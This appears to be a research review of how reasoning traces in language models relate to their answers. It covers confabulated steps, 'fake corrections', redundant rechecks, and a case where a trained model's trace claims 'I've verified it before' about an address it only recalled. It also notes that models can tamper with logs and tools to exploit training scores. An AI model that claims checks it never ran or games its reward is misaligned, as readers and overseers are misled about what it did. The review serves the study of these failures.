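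The score has practical value too. Removing the half of the steps with the lowest scores preserved most of a model's accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. After training on traces shortened in this way, Nemotron3-Nano-30B used 488 tokens per MATH problem instead of 732, with the same accuracy. (The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but the figures show a reduction of one third.)

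A low score doesn't prove that a step is useless. The method alters numbers, so it is poorly suited to steps made of words. Several redundant steps can also each score low even if the model needs at least one of them.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the written trace by the time the model committed to it. They counted the model as committed once the correct answer's probability passed 30%, as measured by the *logit lens*, a technique that converts a model's internal state into probabilities for the next token.

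Across nine models and seven sets of reasoning problems, the internal signal and the text agreed on 61.9% of steps. Mismatches could fall into several categories at once, and 58.0% of those detected were classed as *confabulated* steps, in which the internal signal barely changed while the model continued to write what looked like deliberation.

Two interventions suggest that models don't need much of this text. When the researchers replaced the text of confabulated steps, accuracy changed by only 0.2 points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps hurt accuracy more. When they cut traces short, stopping at a confabulated step gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than stopping at a random step. This second result is weaker evidence, because confabulated steps may come later on average, which would leave more of the useful reasoning in place.

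The timing measure tracks only the probability of the correct answer, so it can't show when a model has settled on a wrong one, which is when a check could be useful.

A model may write a correction without changing its reasoning. Jiang and colleagues inserted prompts into Qwen3-8B's traces stating that it had made an error. During its first solution, the model identified and fixed the error in 67.1% of cases. In later solutions, 64.2% of its responses were "fake corrections", in which it edited the wording but continued from the original mistake, and another 31.1% did not correct the error at all. Counting apologies and revisions in these traces would therefore greatly overestimate how often the model changed course.

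### Models that learn to correct themselves

Training can make checking more effective. In *S2R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned three small models on traces that alternate between attempts at a problem and verdicts on them. Each wrong attempt came from the model itself and was followed by a verdict that it was wrong, and each trace ended with a correct solution. Traces for harder problems had more attempts, up to four. Like VeriFY, S2R excludes the wrong attempts from the loss.

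The second stage used online reinforcement learning. In one version, the model earned 1 point if its last solution was right and lost 1 if it was wrong. Another version scored every attempt and every verdict separately. The table shows average accuracy on seven sets of mathematics problems, and its reinforcement learning results come from the first version. For comparison, the last column gives the result of fine-tuning each model on an equal number of traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, a larger reasoning model.

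| Model | Start (%) | S2R fine-tuning (%) | S2R with reinforcement learning (%) | QwQ traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.6 | 36.7 | 40.3 | 39.5 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 35.3 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.6 | 59.3 | 62.4 | 58.4 |

S2R fine-tuning alone did almost nothing for Llama, the model that Chen and colleagues also started from. It did far more for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, raising its score on the MATH500 test from 51.0% to 81.6%. Ordinary distillation from QwQ's traces raised the same model to 80.2%, so most of the gain did not depend on S2R's particular format for checking. The final S2R models beat the distilled ones by 0.8 to 4.0 points, but only the S2R models had the extra reinforcement learning.

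Ma and colleagues also measured corrections directly and found that, after reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B corrected more wrong first answers and changed fewer right ones to wrong ones. This is better evidence of self-correction than the overall scores. Kang and colleagues, in contrast, found that reinforcement learning mainly improved first answers. One difference is that S2R requires a verdict after every attempt and a new attempt after every negative verdict, whereas the models in Kang and colleagues' study could write reflections that had no effect.

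The checking method also affects how many errors a model catches. When models checked an answer by solving the problem again, they tended to approve it. With this method, the verdicts for Qwen2.5-Math-7B were correct for 91% of right answers but only 57% of wrong ones. When models were told to check without re-solving, the figures were 83% and 68%. Ma and colleagues used the second method for training because it was less biased towards approval, although it was less accurate overall.

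### Why a weak checker can still help

*Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that a checker doesn't have to be very good to be useful. The proof covers a simplified task in which a model proposes one step at a time, checks it, and tries again if the check rejects it.

Let μ be the chance that a proposed step is right, r the chance that the checker rejects a right step, and w the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the model keeps trying until the checker accepts a step, the chance that the accepted step is right is

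μ(1 − r) / [μ(1 − r) + (1 − μ)w]

This is higher than μ whenever r + w is below 1, meaning the checker is more likely to accept a right step than a wrong one. If the checker guesses at random, r + w equals 1 and the value stays at μ.

If 70% of proposed steps are right, and the checker rejects 20% of the right steps and accepts half of the wrong ones, an accepted step has a 79% chance of being right (0.56/0.71). The chance of solving a ten-step problem in which every step must be right then rises from about 3% to 9%, and the model needs an average of 1.4 attempts per step. S2R's verdicts for Qwen2.5-Math-7B easily meet the condition, with error rates of 17% and 32%.

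The proof assumes unlimited attempts and the same chance of success each time. In practice, a rejected attempt may mean the model can't solve the step, so further attempts are less likely to succeed. Yu and colleagues show that the checker must then reject fewer correct steps to be useful.

They also trained very small models, with 1 to 16 million parameters, on multiplication and Sudoku. Checking helped in most cases, as long as the checker didn't reject too many correct steps. Learning to check often improved the models even with checking turned off at test time. This resembles Kang and colleagues' finding that training on reflections improves first answers.

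After reinforcement learning, the small models rejected fewer correct steps but also accepted more wrong ones, so they mostly became more lenient rather than better at checking. Ma and colleagues, however, found that their 7-billion-parameter model became better at detecting errors. Both results could hold if the effect depends on the model or the task, but the difference is a reason to measure both error rates after training, as well as the final score.

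### Removing checks that aren't needed

If most checks are unnecessary, a model should be able to skip them without losing accuracy. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, noticed that passages affirming earlier steps tended to start with words to which the model gave a lower probability. They blocked the word "wait" whenever its probability was low. Traces from five models became 8.4% to 18.7% shorter, with nearly the same accuracy.

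*Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *rethinking*, in which a model changes its strategy, from *rechecking*, in which it verifies an intermediate result. By GPT-5's classification of the steps, 85% to 95% of rechecks found no error. These checks occur throughout the trace, so the pattern Kang and colleagues found also appears before a model reaches an answer.

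Long and colleagues then interrupted rechecks by inserting a statement that the result needed no further checking. In one version, they interrupted every recheck. In the selective version, they compared each recheck with 10,000 earlier ones and interrupted it only if more than 80% of the 30 most similar ones had been unnecessary. The table shows average changes on five sets of mathematics problems.

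| Model | All rechecks: accuracy (points) | All rechecks: trace length | Selected rechecks: accuracy (points) | Selected rechecks: trace length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −1.4 | −11.4% | +0.5 | −8.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −2.5 | −11.0% | −0.9 | −7.8% |
| QwQ-32B | −1.7 | −12.7% | +0.6 | −8.9% |

Interrupting every recheck lowered accuracy in all three models, so at least some of the rechecks were helping. Interrupting only selected rechecks kept accuracy roughly level. The paper's headline saving of up to 20.3% comes from interrupting every recheck, and the selective version saved 16.8% on the same problems.

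The share of useful checks also varies. About 30% of the rechecks in the collection of earlier cases had been necessary, compared with 5% to 15% in the main analysis. The difference could be because the collection's problems came from a different source or because the researchers discarded unclear cases.

### What carries over to factual answers

Chen and colleagues classified the kinds of reasoning in their trained model's traces and found a wider mix than in mathematics traces, including synthesis, summary and comparison, with less emphasis on self-verification. Even if none of the checks corrected anything, the rest of the trace could still help by gathering facts or selecting which ones to include. The classification describes the text of the traces but does not show which parts affect the answer.

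The percentages from mathematics don't apply to long factual answers either. A mathematics trace leads to one final answer, so a program can track each change from one candidate answer to the next. A long factual answer contains many claims, and the model may check only a few of them. It also does each check from memory instead of by a fresh calculation, as with the street address in the Bellevue trace.

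The logit lens is of limited use for long answers because a page of text has no single answer whose probability researchers could track. The closest test in Li and colleagues' study is MMLU-Pro, which is knowledge-heavy. On that test, agreement between the internal signal and the text ranged from 12.8% to 91.6% depending on the model, so there is no typical figure to apply to long answers.

The biggest difference from checking mathematics is that a factual check can succeed without finding the right answer, because a biography can omit a date, whereas a mathematics problem needs a solution. Kang and colleagues' categories don't include this outcome, so applying them to a biography would miss checks that make it more accurate.

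Yu and colleagues' condition, however, does carry over. If a model drops the claims it rejects, the same formula gives the precision of the claims that remain. Suppose a draft has 20 true claims and 20 false ones, and the check keeps 18 of the true claims and 14 of the false ones. Precision rises from 50% to 56%, although the model has corrected none of the false claims and kept most of them. But if the model has stored the false claims as firmly as the true ones, it will accept both equally often, and the check will shorten the answer without raising its precision.

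### A deletion test for single claims

Zhao and colleagues' method could be adapted to test the checks in long factual answers, but the test has to separate the effect of first stating a claim from the effect of re-examining it later. Changing a number in the trace would not be enough, because the trace partly serves as a draft, and the model will often copy a changed date into the answer.

Suppose a trace gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened, and later contains the passage "Let me check the year. I'm not certain, so I'll write 'the early 1930s'." Researchers could prepare three versions of the trace up to that point:

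- the original, including the check
- the same text without the check
- the same text with the check replaced by a passage of equal length about another claim

The model would then continue each version and write, say, 20 answers. It has to write a new continuation of the trace because the original may already reflect the result of the check. The researchers would also have to block new checks of the same year, since Long and colleagues found that models sometimes restart a check after an interruption. The third version would show whether any effect comes from the content of the check or just from the extra text at that point.

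For each answer, researchers would record whether the claim is unchanged, corrected, vaguer or missing. Human fact-checkers should judge whether the claim is true, because automatic scorers make too many mistakes on individual claims.

True and false claims need to be counted separately. In a hypothetical set of 300 true claims and 100 false ones, each with a check, suppose 90% of the true claims and 80% of the false ones reach the answer without the checks, compared with 85% and 60% with them. The checks have then removed 20 false claims but also 15 true ones, and precision has risen from 77% to 81%. If the false claims had appeared equally often with and without the checks, the checks would not have guarded against error, even if they sounded careful.

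The false claims should be ones the model generated itself, even though planting errors in the trace would be quicker. A model can detect a planted date because it learned a different one in training, but its own false dates often come from the same learned information it uses to check them.

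## What can a reader conclude from a trace that says a fact was verified?

A reader can conclude very little from a trace that says a fact was verified unless the system also keeps a record of what it looked up. A model without a search engine can write "verified" about something it only recalled, and training that scores only the final answer doesn't discourage this. In the Bellevue example from Chen and colleagues' appendix, training made the answer more accurate, but the trace that precedes the answer describes a check that never took place.

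### The Bellevue trace

In its trace, the trained Llama model gave the hospital's address as 462 First Avenue and added, "This information should be correct, as I've verified it before." The address is correct, but the model could not look anything up and had no memory of earlier conversations, and the address does not appear earlier in the trace.

In the same trace, the model writes that it will "verify" the hospital's history and "check" its location. Both times, it then states a fact without considering an alternative or giving a reason to believe it. Here, "verified" means at most that the model recalled the address.

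The answer itself is still a clear improvement. The table compares some of its details with those in the starting model's answer.

| Detail | Starting model | Trained model | Correct information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding | 26 April 1738 | 1736 | 31 March 1736 |
| Location | East Village | 462 First Avenue, Manhattan | 462 First Avenue, in Kips Bay |
| Beds | 1,600 | No figure | 898 |
| Psychiatric ward | Dates from 1839, founded by Samuel Woodward | No year or founder | The starting model invented both details |
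| Emergency visits | Over 170,000 a year | No figure | The starting model invented the figure |
| Insulin coma therapy | Not mentioned | Bellevue contributed to its development | Manfred Sakel introduced it in 1927, while working in Europe |

In their commentary, Chen and colleagues single out three factual errors in the starting model's answer: the year and the founder it gives for the psychiatric ward, and the number of emergency visits. The trained model's answer contains none of these. It is more accurate partly because it contains fewer specific statements. It names no individual, and its only date is 1736. It also gives the address twice and pads some facts with general remarks, such as that a busy emergency department plays a critical role in urgent care.

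Chen and colleagues write that, in the trace, the model double-checks details and leaves out those it was unsure about. The printed trace doesn't show the model leaving out uncertain details. It contains no mention of a founder of the ward or a number of visits, and so no decision to drop them. Training may instead have made the model less likely to produce such details at all.

The trace lists the development of insulin therapy among Bellevue's achievements, and the next sentence is a reminder to "be careful not to mix up historical events". The model still put the claim in its answer, in slightly weaker form. Sakel introduced the treatment nine years before he moved to the United States, so it did not originate at Bellevue, though the hospital may have contributed to its later use. Chen and colleagues nevertheless present Bellevue's role as something the model knew, and describe it as the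 first use of the therapy in history. Experts looking for errors can evidently miss a plausible one in a trace that sounds careful.

### How false claims of checking survive training

The habit starts with the two hand-written example traces in the prompt that generated the fine-tuning data. Both contain checks that only restate the fact. The trace on the Haymarket Riot contains the line "let me double-check the date of the executions", then immediately repeats the date and calls it correct. It then "double-checks" the number of executions by repeating that there were four. The Pech Merle trace confirms the year the cave opened to visitors with "yes, that's right". Fine-tuning then made the Llama model more likely to write checks of this kind.

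Online training came next, and its reward barely depends on what the trace contains. VeriScore extracts claims only from the answer, so the precision and detail terms depend on the answer alone. The relevance judge also compares answers and is instructed not to verify facts. Only the format rule concerns the trace, and it requires that one be present.

Suppose two responses contain the same answer, but one trace includes "I've verified it before" and the other includes "I recall this address". Both responses get the same score for precision, and the judge has no grounds for treating them differently, so the honest wording, "I recall this address", gets no extra reward.

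Training scores a trace by its answer, so a remark about verification that doesn't affect the answer will sometimes get a good score and sometimes a bad one. Over many samples these effects roughly cancel, so training should leave the remark about as common as it was after fine-tuning. But if writing the remark makes the model more likely to include a correct address in its answer, training makes the remark more common, even though it is untrue.

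Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the general problem in a survey of how models exploit imperfect scores. They define the gap between what developers want and what training measures as

Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

Here x is the question, y is the response, r\* measures how well the response meets all of the developers' aims, and r̃ is the score used in training. A false claim to have checked a fact lowers r\* but leaves r̃ unchanged. The survey attributes such gaps to compression. A scorer reduces many qualities of a response to one number, so a sound argument and a fabricated one can receive the same score. This is a hypothesis about reward hacking in general, but it describes Chen and colleagues' reward well.

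The Bellevue remark isn't itself reward hacking, because it didn't raise the score. It survived because the training never graded claims made before the answer. Chen and colleagues write in their plain-language summary that the trained model refrains from unsupported claims "when answering questions", which doesn't cover claims made earlier in the trace.

### A judge model's ratings of the traces

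Chen and colleagues also tried to measure whether the traces were useful. They used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the model that had classified the kinds of reasoning in the traces, to rate from 0 to 10 how much each trace had helped produce a more factual, detailed and relevant answer. The vast majority scored 9 and the rest scored 8.

The researchers rightly suspected that the judge had no reliable way to assess helpfulness, and left the scores out of the main paper. The judge received each answer only together with its trace, so it couldn't compare the answer with one written without that trace. It had no evidence about the facts either. It could therefore rate only whether the trace looked like text that leads to a good answer, as a trace full of remarks about verification does. The scores also hardly varied, so they couldn't distinguish useful traces from useless ones.

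### Whether stated certainty tracks accuracy

Traces contain expressions of doubt as well as claims of verification, and these could be informative even if the described checks did not happen. Xu (2026), in *Can You Trust What I Think?*, tested this on biographies with five distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, three based on Qwen (1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters) and two on Llama (8 and 70 billion).

Xu split each trace into sentences and had a language model discard those that only planned the answer. The model labelled the remaining sentences, which stated facts, as high certainty, low certainty or speculation by their wording. Xu then used FActScore's procedure to check the facts in the trace and in the finished biography against Wikipedia. Finally, a judge model matched each fact in the biography with the sentences in the trace that supported it.

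The models included confidently stated facts in their biographies only modestly more often than doubtful ones, and they still included many speculative facts. Stated certainty matched correctness to some degree in models with 8 billion parameters or more, but not in the smaller ones. The difference between 7 and 8 billion parameters could partly reflect the model family, because both smaller models are Qwen models and the 8-billion-parameter one is a Llama model. Xu also did not test models trained for factuality, so the result may not apply to Chen and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter Llama.

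Where the trace's wording is informative, a program can use it to filter the answer. Xu tried removing facts with no support in the trace, then those based on speculation, then those based on low-certainty sentences. This could raise precision, but it removed some detail. For example, suppose a biography makes 25 claims backed by confident sentences, 20 of them true, and 15 backed by doubtful sentences, 6 of them true. Its precision is 65%. Removing the 15 doubtful claims raises precision to 80% but also removes 6 true claims.

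Xu also asked the models to judge whether single facts from their own biographies were true. They did this better when given the fact alone than when also given the full trace, which could mislead them. Similarly, the checks in Dhuliawala and colleagues' prompting method worked better when the model did not have its draft in its context. A trace that states a false date confidently may lead the model to accept the date again. This is a reason not to ask a model to confirm a claim in the same conversation where it first made the claim.

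The trace still contained some information about whether a fact was true. Xu trained a separate classifier, a Qwen model with only half a billion parameters, to predict this, and it did best when given both the fact and the matching sentences from the trace. The extra text may have helped because the classifier had learned from examples with known outcomes and saw a few relevant sentences instead of the whole trace. Even so, its decisions depended heavily on features of the fact itself, such as how general it was.

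These results are preliminary. Xu describes them in a two-page paper without giving the scores, and calls for tests on more models and datasets. The three labels also cover certainty in general, so "I've verified it before" would presumably count as high certainty, as would a plain confident statement. The study therefore doesn't show whether a stated fact is more likely to be true when it comes with a claim of verification.

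### How well people read traces

Readers may be poor at judging from the text whether a check mattered. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) found that people are very poor at a closely related task. The study used 30 traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on 15 school mathematics problems, not factual answers.

The researchers first measured which sentences in a trace affected a later one. They deleted one earlier sentence and had the model rewrite the later sentence with random sampling turned off. If the meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced the later one. A language model rated the similarity of the old and new versions from 0 to 10. The researchers counted ratings of 2 or lower as a change and 8 or higher as no change, and left out the cases in between.

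They then recruited 80 people with university degrees and gave each of them 50 questions. Each question showed part of a trace with four sentences marked, only one of which had influenced the target sentence. Participants also saw how the target sentence would begin if the influential sentence were missing. They identified the influential sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. People who took longer over a question did no better, and neither did those with a scientific background or more experience of AI.

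One question shows why the task is hard. It uses a problem about how far James runs each week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One option restates the problem, including the 60 metres, but the correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", which looks like filler.

Participants chose correctly on 38% of questions about DeepSeek-R1's traces but only 21% of those about Qwen3's, which is worse than guessing. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the popular choice was right 40% of the time (the abstract says 42%). Levy and colleagues call this agreement a shared illusion. That is a little harsh, since 40% is better than both guessing and the average participant, but it amounts to only 10 correct choices.

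The test measures influence on the wording of one later sentence, not on the final answer. The model would probably still have multiplied the same numbers without the sentence about breaking the problem down. The test also didn't measure whether people trusted the traces, or whether words such as "verified" made them more trusting. Xu cites a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues as evidence that how a model expresses uncertainty strongly affects how much people rely on it. If so, an unfounded claim of verification could mislead readers, and Levy and colleagues' results suggest that reading the trace closely won't prevent this.

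### What could make "verified" meaningful

Developers could score the trace as well as the answer. Li and Ng's FSPO does this for short questions and mathematics by comparing each sentence of the trace with supplied evidence. But this checks only facts about the world. A document about Bellevue can confirm the address, but it can't confirm or contradict a statement that the model checked the address earlier. FSPO would presumably give that statement a neutral score of 0.

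Statements about checking need to be compared with something different, a record of what the system did. This would be easy in Chen and colleagues' setting, because the model had no tools and any claim to have looked something up was false. A program could flag every such claim without running a search. Training could then penalise these claims, and the model might write "I recall" instead of "I've verified". The trace would then describe what the model did more accurately, but the model would not have checked the address any better than before.

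If the model had a search tool, a program could log every query and the pages returned. For each "verified" in the trace, the program would look for an earlier log entry that supports that particular fact, and if it found none, it would replace "verified" with "from memory". A page listing 462 First Avenue would support the address. The claim about the origin of insulin coma therapy would fail, because a good search would return Sakel's name and the year 1927.

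A program other than the model has to write the log, because models can tamper with logs and tools to exploit a score, as the survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues notes. The reader also needs to know that an entry proves only that a lookup took place. A judge model still has to decide whether the page supports the claim, and automatic judges often accept claims they should reject. When a model checks a fact by answering the question again from memory, as in VeriFY, the check should have its own label, such as "recalled twice", because the model can repeat the same error.

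Chen and colleagues suggest future work in which the model would reason about which details it is unsure of, search for them and inspect the results. They note that earlier work trained models to do this on short questions and that long answers have received less attention. Their proposal is meant to make answers more accurate, but such a system would also produce the necessary log.

Hiding the trace from users takes less work. It would have worked in the Bellevue case, where the false account of checking appears only in the trace. But it would also hide useful doubts, such as the warning in the Bellevue trace that the information might be out of date. Developers could keep the full trace for researchers and include the important doubts in the answer.

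The best immediate step for systems that show their traces is probably to add a label such as "Draft written from memory; no sources consulted." That would be true of the whole Bellevue trace, and the software can add it automatically because it can detect whether the model ran a search. This follows Levy and colleagues' advice to investigate reasoning text rather than take it at face value. Neither their study nor Xu's tested whether readers would pay attention to the label.

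### The case against rewarding how a trace looks

A serious objection to any remedy that scores the trace during training is that the model may learn to write traces that get high scores without being better. Wang, Tian and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A score may track quality well at first, but strong optimisation pushes the model towards unusual responses that the scorer rates inaccurately.

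The helpfulness ratings show how this could happen. If Chen and colleagues had added them to the reward, most groups of four responses would have received four identical ratings, which would have had no effect on the GRPO update. In the remaining groups, the update would have favoured whatever led the judge to give a 9 instead of an 8. The judge couldn't check the facts, so it might well have given the higher rating to responses that talked more about verification.

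Penalizing every false statement in the trace carries a similar risk, because a model can avoid the penalty by no longer writing out tentative ideas. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that scoring the full trace made results on LongFact worse, and suspected that their checker had treated such ideas as errors. A model trained this way might still make the same doubtful claims in its answers, but its trace would no longer contain the hesitation that, in Xu's larger models, gave some indication of which claims were wrong. The trace would also be less useful to researchers who want to monitor the model by reading it.

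Hiding the trace from the graders avoids this pressure, and Chen and colleagues' reward mostly does this. The drawback is that nothing corrects a false statement about checking, as the Bellevue remark shows. Training also still affects the trace's wording, through the hand-written examples and the reward for each answer.

The objection is much weaker against a reward based on a search log. A scorer using only the text can't distinguish a real check from an imitation, but with a log it can compare the trace with the recorded searches, and rewording the trace would not add a missing entry. The model could still learn to run pointless searches on easy facts in order to describe them as verified, so the reward should count only lookups of details that are in doubt.
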